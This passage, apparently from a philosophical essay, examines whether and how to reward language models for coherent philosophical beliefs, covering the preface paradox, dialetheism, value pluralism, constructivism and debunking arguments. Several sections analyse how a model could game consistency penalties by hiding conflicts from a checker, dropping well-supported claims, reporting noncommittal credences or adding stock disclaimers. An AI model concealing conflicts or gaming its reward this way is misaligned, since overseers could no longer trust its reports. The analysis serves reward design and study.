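Someone who believes a claim and its negation therefore has almost no defence, while the philosopher has a good one. (With credences of 0.9, she should stop believing her fifty claims if she considers an error more than nine times as bad as a truth is good, but because she lacks confidence in them rather than because they are inconsistent.) The four trolley claims fall between these cases. A person who minds errors only twice as much as she values truths can accept all four without guaranteeing a worse result than suspending judgment.

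Niko Kolodny denies that consistency as such gives anyone a reason to believe anything. Daoust (2020) sets out his argument in *Consistency, Obligations, and Accuracy-Dominance Vindications*. When we form beliefs, what matters is whether they are likely to be true on the evidence, and a perfectly consistent set of beliefs can be entirely false or improbable. In *Why Be Disposed to Be Coherent?* (2008), Kolodny calls the idea that there are requirements of consistency as such the "Myth of Formal Coherence".

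Kolodny can still explain what is wrong with believing a claim and its negation. The evidence never sufficiently supports both, so at least one of the beliefs lacks sufficient support. On this view, the contradiction is a sign that the model has failed to respond to evidence, and a developer should use it to find where. Rewarding the model just for removing the contradiction would be a mistake, because the model can do that by discarding the belief that the evidence supports. This seems to be the right lesson for training, even if Kolodny goes too far in denying that consistency has any value. The accuracy argument gives a reason to avoid contradictory pairs.

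### Living with a contradiction

Gilbert Harman's *Change in View* (1986) distinguishes logic from reasoning. Logic determines what follows from a set of claims, but not which claims to give up when a contradiction follows. Someone who discovers a contradiction in their beliefs may not know how to remove it, or may have more urgent things to do. Harman thought it could then be reasonable to keep the beliefs and avoid inferences that exploit the contradiction.

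Such inferences can lead to any conclusion. In classical logic, "one may push" implies "one may push or the moon is made of cheese". Together with "one may not push", that implies that the moon is made of cheese. Nobody would be fooled by that, but a person who accepts all four trolley claims could argue for pushing from (a), (c) and (d) or against it from (b), whichever suited her. Under Harman's advice, she would make neither argument until she had resolved the conflict.

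*Rational Belief in the Impossible* (1991) takes the stricter position that one can rationally hold inconsistent beliefs, but not beliefs one knows to be inconsistent. On this view, Makinson's author would be irrational. If a training penalty followed this rule, a model could avoid the penalty by never checking its beliefs for consistency.

Nicholas Rescher argued in a 1985 book, *The Strife of Systems*, that philosophical problems typically arise from sets of claims that are plausible individually but incompatible together. The four trolley claims are an example. Rescher thought that philosophers have to restore consistency, but that they usually do it by drawing a distinction that saves part of a claim rather than by dropping the whole claim. For example, someone could replace (c) with the claim that the two trolley cases are alike in how many people die but differ in how the one death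 helps to save the five. Finding a good distinction takes longer than dropping a claim, and a penalty that stops as soon as the conflict disappears doesn't reward a model for the extra work.

Graham Priest defends a more radical view, dialetheism, on which some contradictions are true. His main example is the liar paradox, which comes from the sentence "This sentence is not true." If the sentence is true, then it is not true, because that is what it states. If it is not true, then what it states is correct, so it is true. Priest concludes that it is both. He avoids the conclusion about the moon by using a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not imply everything. This logic rejects the step from "A or B" and "not A" to B, because A might be both true and false.

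Most philosophers reject dialetheism, the view that some contradictions are true, but only after considering arguments about the liar sentence and about which logic is correct. A penalty on every contradiction would train a model to reject dialetheism whatever the arguments. But even Graham Priest, who defends dialetheism, thinks true contradictions are rare, so his view doesn't excuse most inconsistencies. A detective who finds a contradiction in a suspect's story should still conclude that something in the story is false.

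### Defending a view without believing it

The philosopher with fifty claims may not believe them. Some philosophers think that disagreement among equally capable people should make each of them much less confident, perhaps so much less that nobody should believe a controversial philosophical thesis. Zach Barnett argues that philosophers can still hold such views sincerely by setting aside the disagreement and asking which view the arguments support. The resulting inclination towards a view need not be a belief.

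This practice helps a group. If five people vote on the answer to a logic problem, the vote is more informative when each reports their own reasoning than when four defer to the first. Like Lewis's witnesses, the voters are more useful if they haven't adjusted their answers to match.

Fleisher's *Defense of Endorsement* lists several proposed alternatives to belief, including inclination, hypothesis, acceptance and speculation. He adds endorsement, a resilient commitment to a favoured view that a person advocates during inquiry.

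Plakias (2022), in *Publishing, Belief, and Self-Trust*, argues that philosophers need not believe what they publish. A rule requiring belief would be hardest on humble authors, who doubt their own arguments because others disagree, and easiest on arrogant ones. It would also do little for readers, who need an author's evidence more than the author's opinion. Plakias imagines reviewing a paper anonymously, recommending it for publication, and then learning that its author has just published the opposite view. The reviewer should be surprised but should not change the recommendation.

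Critics reply that an author who doesn't believe an argument presumably has a reason to doubt it, and that readers should hear that reason. Basu, in *Against Publishing Without Belief*, compares the pressures on academics to publish with the pressures that spread misinformation in journalism. Plakias discusses a compromise proposed by Fleisher, under which authors need not believe claims they make to promote debate but should believe claims that readers will take on trust, such as an encyclopedia article's summary of other people's work. Plakias questions the distinction because most papers contain both kinds of claim.

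The distinction is easier to apply to a language model, because a user can ask explicitly for either kind of answer. If a user asks for the best case for pushing the man, and later for the best case against, the model does not contradict itself by writing both. A consistency penalty on both essays might train the model to argue badly for one side. The penalty should therefore cover only what the model asserts as its own view.

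That creates a loophole, since a model could describe any awkward claim as something it is merely defending. Defending a claim can also lead to believing it. Plakias cites evidence that people assigned a position to defend become more convinced of it and worse at noticing its flaws. A developer who trained a model on the model's own essays would need to check whether the same thing happened to it.

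### Four penalties for fifty claims

Suppose a model has the philosopher's credences, and a developer asks it about the fifty claims and then asks whether at least one of them is false. The table lists five possible responses and their expected scores under those credences when R = 1 and W = 2. The flat penalty deducts a fixed amount if the accepted claims can't all be true, and the pairwise penalty deducts something for each contradictory pair.

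| Response | Expected score | Flat penalty? | Pairwise penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts all fifty and says that at least one is false | 36.0 | Yes | No |
| Accepts 49 and says that at least one of the fifty is false | 35.3 | No | No |
| Accepts all fifty and doesn't answer the last question | 35.0 | No | No |
| Accepts all fifty and says that none is false | 33.0 | No | No |
| Takes no position on anything | 0 | No | No |

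The flat penalty falls only on the best response, so training would push the model towards whichever of the others was easiest to learn. It might give up a well-supported claim, deny that it makes mistakes, or become vague. A larger penalty would only increase this pressure.

The pairwise penalty doesn't apply to the best response, because none of the 1,275 pairs among the 51 claims is contradictory. But it doesn't apply to the other four responses either, and it would miss the conflict between the trolley claims. A model could learn to avoid blatant contradictions while spreading the same conflicts over three or more claims.

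A developer could instead penalise inconsistent sets up to a certain size, using the accuracy argument to choose the limit. If an error subtracts four times as much as a truth adds, the limit is four claims. The penalty would then apply to the trolley claims but not to the preface. But a model could avoid the penalty by splitting one claim into several smaller ones until the conflict involved more than four. The developer would also have to choose which groups of claims to examine, since there would be too many to check.

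Of the four penalties, the one on credences best separates serious conflicts from ordinary fallibility. Coherent credences in the four trolley claims cannot total more than 3, so the penalty applies to a model with 0.9 in each but not to one with 0.75 in each. For the fifty claims and the preface, the limit is 50 and the honest model's total is 46, so the penalty does not apply.

However, a coherence penalty doesn't require the model to admit its fallibility. A model with a credence of 0.9 in each of fifty claims can coherently have any credence from 0 to 0.9 that all of them are true, since the claims might be connected. It can therefore be 90% sure it has made no mistakes and still avoid the penalty. The developer can narrow this range by also asking for the model's credence that both claims in each pair are true. If that credence is 0.81 for every pair, as it should be if the claims are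 independent, the model's credence that all fifty are true can't coherently exceed about 15%.

The model could also avoid the penalty by reporting noncommittal credences, since a credence of 0.5 in everything passes all these checks. Or it could report moderate credences while giving advice as if it were certain, so the developer would have to compare those credences with its recommendations.

### Sparing the conflicts that a model reports

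The last option is to reduce or remove the penalty when a model reports a conflict and explains why it has not resolved it. In the trolley case, a good report would list the four claims with a credence for each, and identify which one the model would give up first and what argument would persuade it to. This would let the model follow Harman's advice and give it time to look for one of Rescher's distinctions. Evaluators would also keep the information they lose when training simply removes a contradiction.

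The danger is that the model would learn to attach a stock remark about "deep tensions" to every answer. Something similar can happen without training. A few examples in the prompt made De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues' model more likely to call dilemmas impossible to resolve. Requiring specific claims and credences would make stock remarks harder to use, but a person or another model would still have to judge whether the explanation was good. The developer could also test the model on new cases to see whether it uses whichever side of the conflict is convenient.

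Honesty has to be cheaper for the model than concealment. Let c be the penalty for a hidden conflict, q the chance that a checker finds it, and f the penalty for a conflict that the model reports. On average, reporting costs less only if

f < q × c

Suppose c is 1 and f is 0.2. If the checker finds 15% of conflicts, as GPT-4o did in the test on fictional places, the average penalty for hiding a conflict is 0.15. That is less than the 0.2 for reporting it, so training would favour hiding it. With a checker that matched o4-mini's performance on that test, training would favour reporting it. Conflicts spread across long philosophical answers are probably harder to find than contradictions about where places are, so a developer shouldn't assume that a checker will do as well on them as o4-mini did on the test.

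Setting f to zero makes the penalty for reporting a conflict smaller than the expected penalty for hiding it, as long as the checker catches some hidden conflicts, but it also removes any pressure to resolve them. The developer could address this by scoring the report separately from the philosophy. OpenAI tried a similar separation in 2025, when it trained a model to follow its answer with a "confession" about whether it had complied with its instructions. The confession's reward depended only on its honesty. For philosophical conflicts, a developer could check honesty by training a copy of the model to hold several claims known to be incompatible, then measuring how often it reports the incompatibility.

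## Do the truths of philosophy fit together?

When a model reports two moral views that conflict, it may have made a mistake, or it may have described morality correctly. A coherence reward penalizes every such conflict, which makes sense only if the true answers fit together.

### Filling gaps by inference

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has been optimistic that language models can correct and complete what they learn because truths form a connected web. The philosopher Matthieu Queloz examines this hope in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (Queloz, 2025). The hope is reasonable for a subject like geography. Suppose a text orders 100 European cities from west to east by comparing each with the next. From those 99 comparisons, a model could work out the order of the other 4,851 pairs. It could also catch a false statement that Prague is west of Paris, because that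 would conflict with many of the other comparisons.

Queloz thinks truths about value may not work like this. Learning that honesty matters more than kindness when a doctor gives a diagnosis doesn't settle which matters more when a friend asks about a haircut. The more such judgments depend on the particular case, the less a model can infer from the ones it has already learned. Forcing them to agree can even introduce errors. Queloz mentions researchers who extracted norms from a language model and then filtered them for consistency. If the real norms conflict, such a filter distorts the model's representation of them.

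*How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) replies that the problem is AI architectures, which are insensitive to systematic structure in any subject. That is harder to believe now that models have produced hundreds of new mathematical results. Even if it were true, it wouldn't answer Queloz, because no architecture can deduce a moral truth from others that don't imply it.

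### Three things "fitting together" could mean

The idea that truths fit together covers at least three claims:

- Truths never contradict one another.
- Truths support one another, so that knowing some of them helps to explain or predict the rest.
- A few principles generate all the others.

Two claims can both be true without supporting each other, such as that Keats died in Rome and that Paris is west of Prague. A reward for consistency assumes only that truths don't contradict each other, which nearly everyone accepts. A reward for mutual support also assumes that truths support each other, since it gives a low score to a true judgment that nothing else predicts. A reward for simplicity assumes that a small number of principles can account for the truths.

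The philosopher W. D. Ross denied this last claim in 1930. He listed seven basic duties, including keeping promises, making up for past wrongs and not harming others, and held that they don't derive from any deeper principle. Suppose seven such principles imply all twenty of an agent's starting commitments. The Beisbart formula for reflective equilibrium gives this theory 0.91 for systematicity, while a single principle that settles the same twenty questions gets 1. With the weights that Freivogel used for the trolley problem, the single principle scores higher overall even if adopting it means reversing eleven of the twenty commitments. If Ross was right, a reward based on this formula and these weights would train a model to give up true beliefs for a tidier theory.

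In *Coherence and Models for Moral Theorizing*, Sayre-McCord (1985) argues that a coherent moral theory is almost certainly wrong. He calls a theory coherent if its principles never conflict, chains of justification connect them all, and together they answer every moral question the theory recognises. Such a theory can have only one first principle. If there were two, they could conflict, and the theory would need a rule for deciding between them. An unexplained rule would break the chain of justification, and a rule that justified both principles would itself be the first principle.

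If two different theories both meet this standard and cover the same questions, they must give different answers to at least one question, or different reasons for the same answer. So unless a coherent theory is exactly right, it conflicts with the true one. A merely consistent theory can leave questions open, so it can be incomplete without being wrong.

The argument is valid, but it treats a single error as failure. Suppose a complete theory answers 95 of 100 moral questions correctly and five incorrectly, while a cautious one answers only 60, all correctly. If a correct answer gains one point and an error loses two, the complete theory scores 85 and the cautious one 60. The cautious theory does better only if an error loses more than seven points. Still, a developer who rewards a model for having an answer to everything is pushing it towards errors it could have avoided. Sayre-McCord objects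 to treating coherence as evidence that one has found a better theory, but not to pursuing coherence in the hope of finding one.

### Conflicts that leave a remainder

Pluralists about value hold that there are several basic values, that people often can't realise all of them together, and that there is no common unit for measuring what they lose by trading one for another. Isaiah Berlin thought liberty and equality conflict in this way. More of one can mean less of the other, and better information would not change that.

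Bernard Williams argued that an obligation can remain after a person chooses to act against it. When two beliefs about geography conflict, at least one is false, and a person who finds out which can drop it. But a bystander who diverts the trolley may be sure that she did the right thing and still feel that she wronged the person on the side track, and she might apologise to the family. Williams took this kind of regret to be a recognition of the obligation she did not fulfil.

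Blum (2023), in *Value Pluralism versus Value Monism*, calls a related line of thought the argument from rational regret. Nobody has reason to regret taking a £20 note instead of a £10 note, because the larger sum contains everything the smaller one offered. So if it is rational to regret rejecting an option, that option seems to have had some value that the chosen one lacked. The argument is weaker than it looks, because a utilitarian who thinks that only welfare matters can also mourn the person on the side track. The five survivors' welfare does nothing for the person who died, so regret may show only that a gain to one person doesn't make up for another's loss.

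Queloz describes conflicting truths about value as inconsistent, but it takes extra assumptions to get a contradiction out of them. Suppose that the bystander ought to save the five, ought not to kill the one, and can't do both. These statements contradict each other only if we add two principles:

1. If someone ought to do one thing and ought to do another, they ought to do both.
2. Nobody ought to do what they cannot do.

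Kantians conclude that one of the obligations was only apparent. Williams rejected the first principle, so all three statements about the bystander can be true. Queloz describes such conflicts in a way that makes them even easier to reconcile. In light of one value the bystander ought to act, and in light of another she ought not to, which is no more contradictory than being tall for a jockey and short for a basketball player.

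So pluralism is a much bigger problem for rewards for support and simplicity than for a reward for consistency, unless the consistency checker counts conflicting obligations as contradictions. Sayre-McCord notes that standard deontic logic, the logic of obligation, does this, though logicians can adjust it to allow such conflicts. A developer who used the standard version would penalise pluralism without having considered it.

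Tests of whether a model's choices are coherent can have the same bias. Ruth Chang argues that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they aren't equally good. A career in philosophy and one in consulting might be on a par for somebody. A slightly higher salary in philosophy may well not settle the choice, as it would if the two careers were equally good. That person could choose philosophy over consulting one day, and consulting over the better-paid philosophy job another day, without misjudging either pair. A test that counts each choice as a preference would find the person's preferences circular, because they also prefer the better-paid philosophy job to the worse-paid one.

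### The case for system

Systematisers reply that many things looked irreducibly different until somebody found a theory that united them. Before Newton, falling apples and the orbiting moon seemed to obey separate laws. Utilitarians claim a similar success in ethics, since effects on welfare can explain why people should usually keep promises, tell the truth and respect property. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, thought that a conflict between moral principles was "absolute proof" that at least one of them needed qualification. The psychologist Joshua Greene wants people to make their values clear and consistent before putting them into machines, and is drawn to utilitarianism because it offers "a unified system for weighing values".

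Ethics has a less impressive record of unification than physics. Sidgwick could not reconcile utilitarianism with the principle that each person should pursue their own good, and he admitted "an ultimate and fundamental contradiction" in practical reason. According to Blum, most philosophers long assumed that there was a single basic value, and pluralism became the dominant view in value theory fairly recently. The trend is therefore not towards unification, although a view's popularity is weak evidence that it is true.

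David Wiggins and Williams argued in 1978 that the comparison with physics fails because ethics has no deeper level of reality for a theory to uncover, as physics has in the microscopic level. A systematiser can answer that nobody knew about the microscopic level either until science found it. But physicists could test their theories against new observations, and moral theorists have no such observations.

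Even science may be less unified than the systematiser thinks. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright describes it as a patchwork of models, each suited to its own domain. Queloz accepts the point but adds that all these models are about one material world. He quotes Thomas Nagel's remark that evaluative beliefs are not "part of the attempt to describe a single world".

Queloz also asks how moral truths could have come to form a system, given that our moral ideas come from many unrelated traditions. This history explains why our moral beliefs don't fit together neatly, but it would explain the same about moral truths only if those truths depend on our beliefs, and philosophers disagree about whether they do.

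### What makes a moral judgment correct?

A moral realist thinks that at least some moral truths hold whatever anyone's attitudes are. If it is wrong to push the man off the footbridge, it would still be wrong if everyone came to approve of it. For a realist, coherence is therefore at best evidence of truth, and it is weak evidence if the truths are disconnected. Realism doesn't imply that they are connected. Queloz reports that Sophie Grace Chappell thinks one can be a realist about values and still deny that they form a system.

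In Sharon Street's constructivism, coherence is part of what makes a judgment about reasons correct. *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a handout for a Harvard seminar, explains that on her view a person has a reason to do something if the judgment that she has this reason withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of her other judgments about reasons. If she judges that she has conclusive reason to get to Rome at once, and flying is the only way, then she has a reason to board a plane, even if she doesn't realise it. So even on this view, her reason to board depends on the facts about how she can get to Rome as well as on coherence with her other judgments.

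In one of the handout's examples, Beth judges that she has conclusive reason both to eat a bowl of chili and to live a long life. She doesn't know that the chili contains peanuts, to which she is fatally allergic. Street would settle the conflict in favour of whichever judgment is more deeply hers, depending on how strongly she holds it and how central it is to her other judgments. The objection in the handout is that anyone who adopts this rule already takes a substantive view about reasons. The same objection applies to a developer who writes the rule into a reward, as it does to the weights in the Beisbart formula.

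The hardest case for Street is the ideally coherent Caligula, an imaginary version of the Roman emperor who values making people suffer above everything and has no conflicting values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics*, her position implies that Caligula really would have reasons to torture people for fun. This verdict is more startling than Kelly and McGrath's on their random killer. Everyone else would still have reasons, from their own values, to stop Caligula.

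Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian constructivist, denies that Caligula is coherent. She argues that people give value to their aims by choosing them, so anyone who values anything must value the rational capacity to choose, and must therefore value it in other people too. If she is right, enough reflection would lead every reasoner to the same basic morality, and coherence would be very valuable. Critics reply that a condition of something's value need not be valuable itself. Even if the argument works, counting contradictions wouldn't reveal Caligula's mistake, because a checker would have to know and accept Korsgaard's argument to find it.

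If Street is right, a model trained until its values were perfectly coherent would judge correctly what *it* has reason to do, provided it also had the relevant facts. This would be true whatever its values were, even if they were Caligula's. If training changed the model's values to make them fit together, it would also change which judgments count as correct, so the developer could not learn from its success whether the change was an improvement. Making the model's values coherent also would not help a user who asks what to do, because on Street's view the answer depends on the user's values.

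Some critics object that her account can't explain moral improvement. In later work she has looked for more objectivity in the problem of attachment and loss, which every agent faces. She thinks an ethics of compassion may be the best answer to it.

Making coherence part of moral truth doesn't make it a good guide for imperfect reasoners, either. Sayre-McCord sketches a view on which a moral principle is correct if it belongs to the best coherent theory of a community's practices. An ideal theorist could find that theory, but everyone else would produce coherent theories that fall short of it. Sayre-McCord's argument that such theories conflict with the truth still applies.

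Some anti-realists, the nihilists, hold that there are no facts about what anyone ought to do. If they are right, no reward can lead a model towards moral truth, including a reward for coherence. A developer might still want coherence so that the model is predictable, or hard to manipulate by rewording a question. Sayre-McCord concedes that someone who gives up objective standards could keep coherence as a protection against arbitrariness, but he thinks this would reduce moral theory to rationalisation.

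### Outside ethics

Logic and mathematics come much closer to Amodei's web, since one theorem can help to prove thousands of others. But Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent set of axioms that a computer could list is enough to prove every truth of arithmetic. Philosophical questions about logic, such as those Priest raises about true contradictions, are less orderly.

In metaphysics, Nagel's reason for expecting scientific truths to be consistent seems to apply, because claims about whether numbers exist or whether time flows are attempts to describe one world. Constructivism is also much less tempting. Bertrand Russell imagined that the world began five minutes ago, complete with memories and records of a past that never happened. A person could believe this with perfect coherence, but hardly anyone would say that the coherence made it true for that person. Coherence can help expose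 errors in metaphysics, but it can't make an answer right.

Other metaphysical disputes may be partly about words. For example, philosophers disagree about whether a lump of clay shaped into a statue is one object or two, the lump and the statue. Both answers may be acceptable ways of counting. If so, rewarding a model for always giving the same one would teach it a convention. Some questions also involve ethics. Whether earlier events determine everything we do is a question about the world, but whether people could then deserve blame depends on what blame is for and when it is fair. The values behind those judgments may conflict.

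## Does knowing how a model was trained discredit its judgments?

The four trolley claims cannot all be true, and a coherence score doesn't show which one to give up. Another way to choose is to ask how someone came to accept each claim. If a person believes that one may not push the man off the footbridge, but the cause of that belief had nothing to do with whether pushing is wrong, then (b) looks like the claim to drop. This is a debunking argument, which undermines a belief by showing that its cause had no suitable connection to the truth. Language models' judgments seem especially vulnerable to such arguments because developers know that training produced those judgments and know what it rewarded.

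### The form of the argument

Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out the form that these arguments share:

1. Some cause explains why a person believes a claim.
2. That cause does not track the truth of such claims.
3. So the person's belief is unjustified.

The simplest case is a belief decided by a coin flip. On some theories of justification, the belief can be justified as long as the person is unaware of the coin's influence, but nobody can reasonably keep the belief after learning where it came from.

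To establish the causal premise, a debunker has to show that the suspect cause excluded any influence that tracks the truth. An embarrassing fact about a belief's history isn't enough. One medical hypothesis traces Karl Marx's views on alienation to a painful skin disease. If the disease only drew his attention to the subject and he then found good reasons for his views, the hypothesis doesn't discredit them. Einstein might never have believed the theory of relativity if he had been a better musician, and that doesn't discredit the theory either.

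Debunking a belief also doesn't show that it is false. If someone believes a claim because a coin landed heads, learning this takes away a reason to believe the claim but gives no reason to deny it, since the coin lands heads as often when the claim is false as when it is true. The opposite belief may have an equally bad origin. Still, Kahane thinks debunking can matter a great deal in ethics, where arguments often end in an intuition that nobody can support further. A general principle may not support the intuition either, because if people accepted the principle through a reflective equilibrium that started from that same intuition, the principle loses its support too.

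### Evolution and the footbridge

Peter Singer applied this reasoning to the trolley cases in *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005). He relied on work by the psychologist Joshua Greene, who scanned people's brains while they judged moral dilemmas. Areas associated with emotion were more active when people considered "personal" violence, such as pushing a stranger off a bridge, than when they considered throwing a switch. The minority who approved of pushing took longer to answer, as if they had to overcome an initial reaction.

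Singer's explanation is that our ancestors lived in small groups where people could hurt each other only at close quarters, by hitting, pushing or strangling, so natural selection gave us a strong emotional response to that kind of violence. Switches that divert trolleys are far too recent to have had a similar effect. Since it makes no moral difference how long ago a method of killing became possible, Singer concludes that the two cases very probably don't differ in any relevant way. He therefore keeps (c), drops (b) and holds that one should push.

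He then uses the argument against reflective equilibrium. He says that a scientific theory has to explain observations, so a scientist can't discard them at will. But a moral theory is about what we ought to do, so it could reject every common intuition and still be the best theory. He therefore sees little point in building a theory to match judgments that come from our ancestors' circumstances. Sandberg (2011) defends reflective equilibrium against this objection, partly by examining the method Singer uses in practical ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways to accommodate the objection, which it credits to Folke Tersman. A person could refuse to count such emotional responses as considered judgments, or could admit them and revise them later in light of the evolutionary explanation. Either way, the debunking argument becomes one more argument for Maya to weigh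 when she widens her equilibrium.

### Sorting with contaminated tools

A more sweeping version of the argument calls the weighing itself into question. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street 2006) argues that natural selection has shaped all our values, including the beliefs that we have reason to stay alive and that we owe more to our own children than to strangers. If we had evolved as lions did, males might feel required to kill other males' young. Street grants that culture and reflection also shape our values, and that the details of her evolutionary claims are speculative.

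Street presents moral realists with a dilemma. If they deny any relation between what natural selection favoured and what is truly valuable, then relying on evolved values is like letting the wind and tides steer a boat to Bermuda, where it would arrive only by luck. They may instead hold that natural selection favoured ancestors who could recognise moral truths. Street replies that this is a scientific hypothesis, and a poor one. A simpler hypothesis is that judgments such as "help those who help you" spread, whether or not they were true, because they led people to behave in ways that promoted reproduction, much as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface.

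Realists might hope that centuries of reflection have corrected the distortions in our values. Street answers that reflection on values always tests some value judgments against others, so if all of them are contaminated, the ones we use to correct the rest are too. Her argument is the old worry about coherence, plus an account of where the judgments came from.

Richard Joyce independently made a similar point in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006). Kahane quotes his remark that the evolutionary account of our moral beliefs "nowhere presupposes that the beliefs in question are true". Joyce thinks moral claims are meant to describe objective facts, so he ends up a sceptic about them, though he suggests that people might keep morality as a useful fiction. Street thinks scepticism is so implausible that we should give up realism instead, which leads her to the constructivism on which Caligula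 has reasons to torture people.

### Arguments that prove too much

Kahane objects that anyone who uses evolution to discredit particular moral beliefs will find it hard to spare others. Singer spares the judgment that five deaths are worse than one, calling it something like a rational intuition, because natural selection would not have favoured impartial concern for strangers. But selection does explain why we care about our relatives and friends. Kahane imagines a man who spends his time counting the blades of grass in his backyard. Someone tells him that his backyard is nothing special and that he ought to count all the grass in the world. If counting grass is pointless, counting more of it doesn't help. Similarly, if evolution discredits our concern for relatives and friends, we can't rescue that concern by extending it to everybody. Utilitarians also rely on the beliefs that pleasure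 is good and pain is bad, which are among the easiest to explain by evolution.

He also points out that debunking assumes moral realism. Someone who thinks values depend on our attitudes doesn't believe there is an independent truth that those attitudes could miss, so Singer's argument gives that person no reason to change their mind about the footbridge case.

In *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, Vavova distinguishes two principles a debunker might rely on. The first is that we can't rationally keep a belief unless we have an independent good reason to think it true. This would also rule out everything we learn through the senses, since we can't show that perception is reliable without using perception. The second, more plausible principle is that we can't rationally keep a belief once we have good reason to think it mistaken. A debunker who relies on it has to produce evidence of error.

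Vavova argues that no such evidence is available when the target is the whole of morality. To show that evolved beliefs differ from the moral truths, one has to know something about those truths. For example, people think evolution can mislead us because it may have favoured suspicion of those who look different, but this reasoning relies on the moral judgment that racism is wrong. A debunker who sets aside every moral judgment can't tell whether evolution led us away from the truth or towards it.

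She thinks the evolutionary story adds nothing in the footbridge case, because many people already believe that pulling a lever and pushing a person don't differ morally, and so can see without the story that their verdicts conflict. But the conflict shows only that at least one of the trolley claims is false, and a causal story that discredited (b) alone would be a reason to reject (b). Singer's story doesn't do this, because evolution also helps to explain why we want to save the five.

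### A third factor

Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, thinks the strongest challenge to realists is to explain why our beliefs about value should correlate with independent truths about it. Two things can correlate because one produces the other or because something else is connected to both.

Enoch proposes an explanation of this kind, which assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. Natural selection pushed our ancestors towards beliefs that promoted survival. Because survival is good, many of those beliefs are at least roughly true, even though they weren't caused by the truths and didn't make them true. Enoch compares this to a pre-established harmony, like that of two clocks that agree because of how they were set, without influencing each other.

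An obvious objection is that evolution would have made us think survival good whether or not it was. Street thinks replies that assume survival is good beg the question. Vavova agrees that they are suspicious but, as she argues, a ban on all moral assumptions also blocks the debunker's argument.

Even if the explanation works, it supports some judgments far more than others. It gives us some reason to trust the belief that injuries are bad, but little reason to trust beliefs about the footbridge case, where somebody dies whatever the bystander does and people disagree about whether the number of deaths alone determines what the bystander should do.

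### What pretraining could pass on

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people wrote. The score does not depend directly on whether a moral claim is true, so any connection to moral truth has to come through the writers. The same is true of geography, but people who write about rivers have usually seen them or consulted someone who has.

A small calculation shows what copying can and cannot do. Let h be the share of moral questions on which the prevailing human view is right, and c the share on which the model reproduces that view. For yes-or-no questions, the model is right in this share of cases:

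h × c + (1 − h) × (1 − c)

If people are right 80% of the time and the model copies them 90% of the time, it is right 74% of the time. If people do no better than chance, the model is right 50% of the time however well it copies. If some bias leaves people right only 30% of the time, the model is right 34% of the time, and copying them more accurately would make it right less often.

So a debunking argument that succeeds against human judgments usually also succeeds against a model's copies of them, even though the model has no children and natural selection never gave it an aversion to pushing people. If that aversion explains why most writers condemn pushing, and their writing explains why the model does, then neither the writers nor the model were responding to whether pushing is wrong. The model's verdict would need other support, such as an argument whose premises don't depend on the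 same aversion.

Training on text adds other filters, including who writes it. Kahane mentions an argument by Tim Mulgan about the experience machine, Robert Nozick's imaginary device that gives people any pleasant experiences they like. Most philosophers think our reluctance to plug in refutes the view that only pleasure matters. Mulgan notes that many undergraduates are not convinced, and that few of those students become philosophers. A model that learns from published philosophy will therefore find a consensus that partly reflects who became a philosopher.

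If debunking arguments fail against human moral judgments, a model's judgments are easier to defend too. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* argues that a purely causal account of moral beliefs will be incomplete if people sometimes hold them because they recognised good reasons. The same would be true of a causal account of our mathematical beliefs. If people do sometimes form moral beliefs this way, the text a model is trained on records judgments that responded to reasons, and a model that only copies them can still be a useful source. People trust encyclopedias on similar grounds, although an encyclopedia can't examine evidence.

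### Approval and written principles

Later training adds other causes. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* describes the usual sequence, in which a model first learns from example answers that people selected or wrote. Human raters then rank the model's own answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and the first model learns to produce answers that the second scores highly.

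This rewards answers that raters approve of, and approval has some connection to moral truth if something like Enoch's third factor is at work. Raters tend to like answers that help people and dislike answers that would hurt them. If helping people is good, approval and goodness will often go together, even if no rater has thought about moral theory. Raters may also prefer an answer because it flatters them, sounds confident or agrees with what they already think, and the connection is weakest in those cases. In the footbridge case, a rater who opposes pushing will probably find an answer that opposes pushing more convincing, so the feedback mostly transmits the raters' verdicts.

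Example answers and rankings can also change a model's moral outlook in ways nobody intended. A possible example is the bias towards answering "no" that Cheung, Maier and Lieder found. This bias is a very clear case of an off-track cause, because which answer counts as "no" depends on the question's wording.

Written principles can guide a model toward the truth only through the judgment of the people who wrote them. Those people may have thought hard and consulted widely, and their principles could easily be better than the average of the training text. But their upbringing can also influence their judgment, and a company that writes principles for its own product has commercial interests. A model that learns to agree with these principles would have learned to agree with different ones just as readily, unless its earlier training made that harder.

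### What a trained endorsement is worth

Anthropic addresses this problem in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. The document explains the reasons for most of its principles, and the company hopes Claude will reach a kind of reflective equilibrium in which it endorses the core values after careful thought. But Anthropic acknowledges that training on the document shapes Claude's endorsement, so it does not treat that endorsement as strong evidence that it got things right. It also wants to know where Claude disagrees.

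There is a good reason to treat agreement and disagreement differently. Suppose that training makes a model endorse 99% of the good principles in its constitution and 95% of the bad ones (the numbers are invented). If a principle had a 50% chance of being good beforehand, the model's endorsement raises that only to 51%. An objection is much more informative, because the model objects to 5% of bad principles and only 1% of good ones:

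P(bad, given an objection) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.01) ≈ 83%

Training a model to agree therefore makes its agreement nearly worthless as evidence, but its objections can still be evidence against a principle. This requires the model to object more often to bad principles than to good ones, which the training doesn't guarantee. An objection may come from unusual pretraining text, or from training that rewarded the model for seeming independent.

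Giving the model reasons along with the principles helps less than one might expect. A model that has read an argument for a principle can check whether the argument is valid and apply it to new cases. But if training also rewards the model for finding the argument convincing, its conviction is another trained response. Outsiders can still evaluate the argument for themselves.

### Running the history again

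Evolutionary debunkers can't test their causal premise directly, because nobody can rerun human evolution without close-range violence to see whether people would still object to pushing someone off a footbridge to save others. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* raises empirical and theoretical doubts about the evolutionary hypotheses behind Street's and Joyce's arguments.

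Developers can do something very close to this with a model. Training leaves records of the text, the feedback and the principles, and a developer can repeat it with one ingredient changed. Three such experiments would bear on the footbridge verdict:

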